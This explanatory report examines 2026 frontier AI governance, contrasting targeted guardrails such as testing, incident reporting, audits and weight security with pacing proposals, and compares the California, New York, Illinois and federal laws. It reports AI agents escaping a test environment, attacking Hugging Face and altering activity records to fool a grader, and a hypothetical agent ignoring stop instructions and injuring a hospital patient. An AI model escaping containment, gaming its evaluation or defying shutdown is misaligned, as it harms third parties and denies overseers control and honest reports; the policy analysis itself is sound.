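# Guardrails without a slowdown: whether governments can regulate frontier AI narrowly while refusing to limit its pace

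## What are guardrails and pacing, and why did governments have to choose in 2026?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, agreements and official practices that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026, governments had to choose between two approaches. They could give the companies that build these models specific duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents, and otherwise let them improve the models as fast as they could. Or they could limit the speed of improvement itself. Several heads of AI companies asked for such limits that year. The US administration refused, but it adopted voluntary testing, commitments to outside audits and demands for incident reports.

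### The terms

A frontier AI system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and five to ten American companies produce such systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington. Carnegie expected these systems to pose distinct risks soon. They might operate with unprecedented autonomy, deceive their users and developers, or help people mount large cyberattacks and make biological weapons.

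A guardrail is a targeted duty on a developer that sets no general limit on how fast capabilities may grow. Examples include testing a model, reporting incidents, admitting an auditor and securing the model against theft. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, by law, by agreement between companies or by treaty. A gate is a rule that bars a developer from training a model, using it inside the company or releasing it to the public until the developer meets a condition. Both approaches can use gates, because a government can tie one to a safety test or to a date.

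A duty to test AI models is like a vehicle inspection, in which a mechanic checks the brakes and tyres of one particular car. A limit on the growth of capabilities is like a speed limit, which binds every driver, even one whose car is in perfect order. If the owner may not drive until the car has passed, the inspection is also a gate. The comparison is imperfect because a car inspection takes only an hour. If every AI developer had to wait months for a test result, the whole field would slow down even though nobody had set a limit.

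People who favour pacing define it differently. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses it to mean that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He stressed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that training and technical progress continue. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, defines pacing as a government moderating when AI above a specified capability level comes into existence. A company that finished its safety work early would lose little time under Amodei's definition but might still have to wait under the AI Futures Project's.

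### Forms that pacing can take

The bluntest pacing measure is a cap on training compute, the processing power used to make a model. More compute has yielded more capable models for over a decade, so limiting the compute per model would also limit capabilities. The AI Futures Project would instead ration compute by purpose. A company would have to spend, for example, at least 70 per cent of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for building stronger models. Auditors with wide access to the company would check the shares. The company would also have to publish the code and results of its safety research, because regulators would struggle to tell that research from capabilities work. If it passed off capabilities work as safety research, it would bear the full cost and give the results to its competitors.

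Governments could also set a minimum wait before a new AI model may help build the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei asked Congress in November 2026 for a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own frontier models this way, except for safety work. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do the research that produces better AI models.

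A stricter limit on AI-automated research would let companies use only older models for it. The AI Futures Project suggests models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would slow research only a little if AI contributes little to it, and much more if AI speeds it up, so the group thinks that people who doubt the acceleration could accept the rule. The public would also get each model before the company's researchers could use it to develop a successor. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, which the group calls doable "with some iteration".

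In a coordinated pause, all the companies stop improving their models at once. The AI Futures Project treats this as a stopgap and as the most extreme version of its compute rule, in which companies reserve all their compute for customers. Companies could still stockpile training data to use after the pause. A treaty would extend any of these measures across borders, if each side could verify what the other was doing. The group argues that domestic limits would slow China somewhat even without a treaty, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

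Under the group's preferred design, independent assessors would estimate the risk that each company's work creates, and the government would cap that risk without setting a speed. The worked example allows each company about a 1 per cent chance per month of an irreversible AI takeover. For comparison, US aviation rules allow one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A company with good evidence of safety could move quickly, so the cap is closer to a condition for proceeding than to a limit on pace. The scheme depends heavily on assessors who can honestly estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The group concedes that a government could abuse it to punish a company it disliked.

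### Slowdown, pause and ban

A temporary slowdown ends on a set date or on a condition that developers can expect to meet, while a permanent ban has no end. The 2023 open letter covered in ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* proposed a slowdown with a set end. The statement that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, launched in October 2025 falls between a temporary slowdown and a permanent ban. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories. The prohibition was temporary on paper, but it would be permanent in effect if the consensus never came.

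In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a pause joined by every relevant country would remove the worry about authoritarian states, and that Amodei has not said whether his other two reasons would then be enough to reject it.

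### From release tests to a limit on speed

Amodei's position changed during 2026. In June he asked for guardrails. Until then, Anthropic had backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, because it believed nobody understood the risks well enough to write more precise rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that this stage was over. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is notably good at finding security flaws in software.

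He modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety in the US. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control (a system that acts against its operators' intentions and cannot be stopped or corrected by them) and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the accompanying legal framework. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers have 15 days to report a serious incident.

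These guardrails required a model to pass a check before release. A model that passed could go on sale, and none of the listed measures restricted how soon a stronger one could follow. Amodei acknowledged that the most powerful systems might come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures, but he thought it was too early to write them.

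The events of the summer changed his mind, and other people's. In July, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, the company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) summarised a reconstruction by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounted that the agents were apparently looking for answers to the test, and that they altered records of their activity to fool the automated grader. Anthropic admitted to similar but less severe incidents in its own evaluations. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

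### The employees' letter

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition deters any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing; they did not yet ask it to slow AI development.

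The letter's restraint attracted signatures from the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, though OpenAI spoke only of a need to pace "at some point in the future", as The Business Times reported in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. A tally that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10, 3 and 2 per cent of their staff by LinkedIn's figures. The signatures are good evidence of worry among senior researchers, but weak evidence about the workforce as a whole.

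The signatories also wanted different things. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao held that companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, and Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, could imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban. Outside the group, Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, complained that the public could take "emerging risks" to mean models escaping from tests, when many signatories had the end of humanity in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to attract a broad range of signatories.

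The letter also shows why governments had to decide. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a situation in which no company can risk slowing down alone, even if all of them would be better off slowing down together. Companies cannot simply agree to hold back their products, because such an agreement between competitors raises antitrust problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

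### The September essay and its sequel

On 12 September Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. The second is that the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned swarm of agents will do. Amodei thought greater capabilities were possible within six to twelve months, and that such a swarm might then take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is his own judgement, and the part of the essay that sets it out gives no model or calculation to support it.

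He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team from an outside body lasting, employee-like access, so that the team can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
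- **Global coordination.** The US and other democracies seek an arrangement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* quotes him as writing that the most effective method is to regulate all US frontier AI companies, since regulation also reaches those that would not cooperate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in parallel, because legislation takes time. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so that a slowdown would not cost the US its lead.

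The June proposal examined models one at a time, while the September proposal aimed to regulate how fast the whole field improves. Amodei had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He now believed that current models were worth studying, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would therefore greatly reduce the danger. Altman agreed and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, also endorsed the call, but expected research to continue and companies to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In that case, progress inside the laboratories would not slow.

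The November sequel turned the plan into five principles for legislation that combine guardrails with pacing: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan, it would now let the government block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. Meanwhile, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

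### The objections and the choice

Many critics looked first at who was calling for pacing. The American Conservative predicted a cartel, since established companies can bear costs that would bankrupt a start-up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and doubted that the industry should police itself. Il Foglio found Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators credible because the company spends money and gives up secrecy to host them, whereas the two kinds of coordination would also bind its rivals. The argument for pacing can be right even if its proponents have a commercial motive, but that motive is a reason to care who writes the limits.

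Il Foglio also raised a more substantial objection. It argued that if agents escape from a badly configured test environment, the remedy is a better environment, prompt incident reports and full liability for negligent releases, none of which requires a worldwide agreement on the pace of technology. That argument is persuasive if we consider only the July attack. But Amodei's case depends on his other premise, that AI-driven research will raise capabilities faster than developers can repair their safeguards, and someone who rejects that premise has little reason to go beyond guardrails.

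*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that President Trump called the warnings a hoax and that his former AI adviser David Sacks saw them as an attempt at regulatory capture. A policy of guardrails without pacing raises three questions. Can the two be separated, or does a strict enough test also limit the pace? Do officials have good grounds for dismissing catastrophic risk as speculation? Do narrow rules lead to stricter ones or substitute for them?

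## What do testing, reporting, audit and security rules require?

In the US, guardrails for frontier AI consist of four duties: testing, incident reporting, outside audits and protection against theft. By the summer of 2026, three states required some or all of them by law. California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. The three laws follow the same template, and the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

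The federal counterpart, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is only a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no step beyond referral to two House committees.

The same two members published a longer discussion draft in June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which is easy to confuse with this bill. The draft covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue and relied on auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill turns one part of the draft into legislative text, according to the same paper's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, but it sets different thresholds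 and has a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license the auditors. It also has no whistleblower provisions, although the table of contents of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists some.

### Who is covered

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short report when releasing it and must report serious incidents. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties.

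The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold but sorts developers by both revenue and spending over the previous three years. A developer is large if it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and very large if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A well-funded company that has only begun to sell its product would count as large under the bill but not in Illinois.

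The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That works if dangerous models keep getting more expensive. But if better methods made them cheaper, a dangerous model could fall below the thresholds, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

### Testing

Before a model is released, evaluators test it for abilities that would be dangerous if someone misused them or if nobody controlled the system. To test hacking, they have the model attack an isolated copy of a computer network and record how far it gets. For biology, they ask it questions that only a trained specialist could answer, or compare how well beginners do a laboratory task with and without its help. For autonomy, they assign it long programming or research jobs and see how much it finishes alone.

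Evaluators often test the model without its safeguards first, to find the upper limit of its abilities, and then restore the safeguards and try to get around them. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the evaluators may have missed the right prompts or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently.

None of the three state laws prescribes these tests. Each requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan called a "frontier AI framework". The plan must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, tests its models against them, reduces the risks it finds and uses the results when deciding whether to release a model. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE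 Act* says that New York and California require identical frameworks and release reports.

A company could therefore write a modest plan and comply with it. But it would have to publish the plan, and it could not quietly drop a promise. The FRONTIER Act would leave less room for modest plans, because the Under Secretary would issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year.

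The developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day of release. In Illinois, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why. A developer that fails to publish or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

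The federal government already has a body that could run such tests, CAISI, but it has little power over developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI in its present form, and the Washington Examiner noted that the June draft would have written it into law. Until Congress passes such a law, CAISI can examine a model that a company hands over and tell the company what it found, but it cannot demand the model or hold back its release if the results are bad. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stronger arrangement. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their bill, which would have required developers to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market.

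### Reporting

An incident report is only as useful as the definition of an incident. SB 315 lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
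- a model deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The FRONTIER Act has almost the same list but doesn't require theft or loss of control to cause injury. If someone stole a model's weights and never used them, the theft would trigger a federal report but not an Illinois one. New York also counts loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

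The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why this condition matters, because OpenAI's agents hurt nobody. The federal bill would probably have required OpenAI to report a loss of control. Under the Illinois wording, the best argument for requiring a report would be that the agents altered records to fool the automated grader. OpenAI could answer that the grader was part of a test and not one of its safety controls. With a narrow definition, officials receive fewer trivial reports, but they also miss reports of near misses that could warn of something worse.

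Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. California gives a developer 15 days, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the threat is imminent. New York allows 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, lists this among the law's marked differences from California's. Illinois and the federal bill also allow 72 hours, or 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In both texts, the 72 hours begin when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that investigates slowly gets a later deadline.

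The first report can be very short. Illinois requires the date, the reason the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. The report goes to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request. From 2029 the agency will publish anonymised totals every year, which will show roughly how often incidents happen but not at which companies. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a similar report every year from January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

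Large developers also have to report on risks from models they use only in-house. In California, they send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. Illinois has the same rule, and the FRONTIER Act would add it at the federal level. These summaries matter to the debate about pacing because a company can use a model for AI research long before it sells it. They give governments regular notice of the risks during that time.

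Some incidents would reach the authorities only through employees. Illinois forbids developers from punishing safety staff who warn officials about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A large developer must also run an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously and give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation.

Illinois requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the law's penalties section covers only large ones, so a smaller company that fails to report breaks the law without facing a fine under that section. The FRONTIER Act would fine any frontier developer up to $1 million per violation and count each day of delay as a new violation, so a company that reported a month late could owe about $30 million.

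### Audits

Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York have no such rule. The Illinois law requires the auditor to check whether a company keeps to its safety plan, but not to judge whether the plan is good enough.

The Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all the materials the audit reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it published. To protect its secrets, it may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The auditor then describes any material departure from the law's requirements, recommends improvements and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary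 and a redacted copy of the report. A bad report does not oblige the company to change anything, but the attorney general can use it as evidence for a lawsuit.

The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit of large developers. Very large developers would also need an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It can then request records, systems and interviews with staff. The developer may set security rules for these visits, but the verifier must disclose in its report any material limit on its access.

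A verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for a softer draft first. If the verifier finds a weakness, it recommends a remedy. The developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The Under Secretary must receive the whole exchange within 30 days of the original report. If new abilities or information undermine an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to send a supplementary report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

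The bill itself penalises a developer that ignores these steps, but not one that answers on time and declines the remedy. The Under Secretary's regulations could close that gap, because they must define when corrective action is mandatory, but they have not been written yet.

The verifier's task is also hard to define. Under the bill, safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. The bill sets no numerical limit on risk, whereas the AI Futures Project proposed a monthly cap. Two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model because one expects AI to bring larger medical benefits.

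A developer hires its own verifier, which gives the verifier a commercial reason to please the developer. But the Under Secretary must revoke the verifier's licence if models it passed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The bill also shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The shield may persuade more firms to enter a new and risky business, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main deterrent to careless work.

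There may not be enough qualified verifiers. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to comply after the first licence went to a verifier with spare capacity. Mandatory assessments might therefore begin a year and a half after enactment, or later. Congress's auditors would report every year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they remain.

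### Security of model weights

A frontier model's weights are a computer file, so anyone who copies them and has enough suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it. A thief can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't switch off the stolen copy or monitor how people use it. Companies guard against theft by limiting how many employees can access the weights, encrypting them, keeping them on isolated machines and watching for large outbound data transfers.

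The laws require a plan for protecting model weights from theft, but don't specify how strong the protection has to be. Frameworks under SB 53 describe the cybersecurity measures that protect the weights, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Illinois specifies protection against both insiders and outsiders. A theft is not itself an offence by the developer, but the developer risks a fine if it failed to take the precautions in its own framework or to report a theft it had a duty to report.

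These duties cover only weights that the developer has kept private. The developer can still publish a model's weights for anyone to download, after which there is nothing left to protect. The FRONTIER Act does not forbid this, but it lists releasing weights as one of the changes to a model that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk and a new public report.

A government can want model weights secured even if it dismisses the risk of losing control of AI. Stolen weights give a rival state or company a product that cost a fortune to develop, and they give criminals a hacking tool without safeguards. These are ordinary problems of espionage and crime, and they arise even if the model always behaves as its operators intend. The same precautions would hinder a model that tried to copy itself to an outside server, so people can support them whether or not they take that danger seriously.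 Security also suits a government that wants to stay ahead of China, because it protects a lead without slowing domestic developers.

### The four laws compared

The penalties for California and New York come from BillTrack50, which summarises state legislation.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2025 | Amended March 2026, effective January 2027 | Signed July 2026, framework and audit from January 2028 | Introduced July 2026 |
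| Published safety plan and release report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if threat is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if risk to life is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if risk to life is imminent |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Under Secretary of Commerce |
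| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, on compliance | Yearly, on compliance; for very large developers also on adequacy, at least every six months |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |
| Power to halt a release on safety grounds | No | No | No | Yes |

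### A release under the Illinois law

A hypothetical company called Calumet earns $2 billion a year and plans to release a new model in Illinois in April 2028. Its disclosure statement, on file since the start of 2027, lists its owners, its address and three people officials can call. Without the statement it may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state, although the fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. On 1 January 2028 Calumet publishes its framework, in which it promises not to release any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons until its filters block nearly all of its testers' attempts to get that help.

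In March the new model crosses the danger threshold, and the filters fail too often. Calumet can delay the release and improve the filters, which is the purpose of the framework. It can release the model anyway and risk a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own rules. Or it can change the framework, which SB 315 allows without anyone's approval as long as the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Calumet could release the model the day after the change and publish its justification four weeks later. The justification would have to be honest, because the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

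Suppose that Calumet repairs the filters, releases the model on 3 April and publishes its transparency report the same day. It does not have to wait for a reply from the state. At 9 a.m. on Monday 12 June, its engineers establish that an agent running on the model has ignored instructions to stop, disrupted a hospital's computers and injured a patient. Calumet must report this to the state by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If other patients are still in danger, it must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If the agent had only scrambled the hospital's bills, Calumet probably would not have had to report anything.

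Later that year the auditor finds that Calumet skipped two of the tests in its framework before the release. Calumet publishes the finding within 30 days, and the attorney general sues. If this is a second violation, the maximum fine is $3 million, or about 13 hours of the company's revenue. Customers, insurers and investors will also read the report, and their reaction could cost Calumet far more than the fine.

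### Which authorities can stop a release

No official in this story could have blocked the model's release on the grounds that it was dangerous. All three state laws require a developer to disclose its risks and keep its commitments, but they leave the decision to release with the company. New York nearly adopted a different rule. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from releasing a model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed that text and replaced it with articles on transparency, reporting, registration and penalties. The duties could still grow, because the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make further rules, according to Davis Wright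 Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the exception because it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "present or impending." A verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

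The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and in an emergency could do so without warning the company. The order would last up to 45 days. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. A final order would require a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, each time making a new finding on current facts. It would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order provided otherwise, later models that learn substantially from its outputs. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

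Except for constitutional challenges, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. They could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Even if the Secretary had acted on weak evidence, the company could lose weeks before anyone outside the department examined the decision, in a market where rivals release new models every few months.

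The bill would also make these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use other existing powers on that ground. Each order requires a finding about a particular developer's model, so a president who believed the whole field was moving too fast could not use this section to slow it with a single decision.

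## When does a guardrail become a speed limit?

A rule can slow AI development without mentioning speed. The size of the slowdown depends on whether developers can keep working while they comply and, if they have to stop, on the conditions for restarting.

Disclosure duties take staff time but don't require waiting, because a company can write its transparency report while its engineers train the next model. A fixed waiting period holds back a finished model for a set number of days, however safe the model is. A gate holds a model back until the developer meets a standard, which might take an afternoon or several years.

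Even a duty that a company can carry out while development continues uses resources. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring a model for misbehaviour takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company with a fixed number of chips that monitors all such work can therefore do about 17 per cent less of it. Few people would call that a speed limit, since the company can make up the loss by buying more chips.

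### Waiting periods in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that capability on some agreed measure doubles every four months, or about 122 days, and that a company must hold each finished model for 30 or 90 days before releasing it. Those periods appeared in a US executive order of June 2026 and an earlier draft of it. After a wait of *w* days, the company's best internal model is ahead of the one on sale by a factor of 2^(*w*/122), which is about 1.19 for 30 days and 1.67 for 90.

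Customers get every model the same number of days late, while the company's internal models keep doubling in capability every four months. The delay gives the public time to prepare without slowing progress.

The result changes if the wait must finish before the next training run starts. A development cycle of 120 days then becomes 150 or 210 days, so only 80 or 57 per cent as many cycles fit into a year. If each cycle doubles capability, the loss compounds:

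| Wait before the next run | Cycle | Cycles per year | Growth after one year | Growth after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 3.0 | 8.2 times | 68 times |
| 30 days | 150 days | 2.4 | 5.4 times | 29 times |
| 90 days | 210 days | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 11 times |

After two years, the company with the 90-day wait has about a sixth of the capability it would otherwise have had. If the wait had applied only to release, its customers would still be behind by a factor of 1.67.

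Real companies fall somewhere between these cases because they can do part of the next job while they wait. If engineers spend 60 of the 90 days on data preparation and experiments they would have had to do anyway, the cycle grows by only 30 days. Companies would also learn to rearrange their work around a rule, so its effect on speed would probably shrink over time.

Delaying the release of one model can also delay the training of the next. If a company pays for each training run with sales of its previous model, postponing those sales by 90 days postpones the run too. A company with large reserves or patient investors can start the run anyway, so the same waiting period would slow a poor developer more than a rich one.

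A wait can also apply to a model's use inside the company, as in Amodei's November proposal to bar a new model from helping build the next one for 60 to 90 days. In the extreme case where AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to the capability of the model doing it, capability grows at a rate *r* that satisfies *r* = *k*·e^(−*rw*), where *k* is the growth rate without a wait and *w* is the length of the wait. A 90-day wait would lengthen the doubling time from 122 days to about 175, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic already observes would lengthen it to about 131. If AI did none of the research, neither wait would affect the growth rate.

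### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a promise of the form "if the model can do X, stop until Y is in place". Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on such promises in September 2023. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that a model would trigger stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if it crossed a danger threshold, such as having enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, describing the early levels in detail but leaving the later ones largely undefined because it didn't yet know what much stronger models would require.

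OpenAI made similar promises in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting both development and deployment in the company policies it compared.

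Such a promise contains no date or growth rate, but it controls the pace because capabilities may advance only as fast as safeguards do. The company loses no time if the safeguards are ready early, but it stops if they are late. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), accepted this consequence in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress, and that a company that cannot meet a safety bar without slowing capability growth should put meeting the bar first.

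The weak point is the evidence, which can be ambiguous and slow to gather. Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. If capability doubles every four months, the newest model at the end of a six-month study is about 2.8 times as capable as the one studied. A company that waited for each study before going on would in effect have a six-month waiting period.

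### How Anthropic changed its pause pledge

Under Anthropic's original pledge, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training of more powerful models if it could not keep up with its safety procedures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the pledge also covered deployment.

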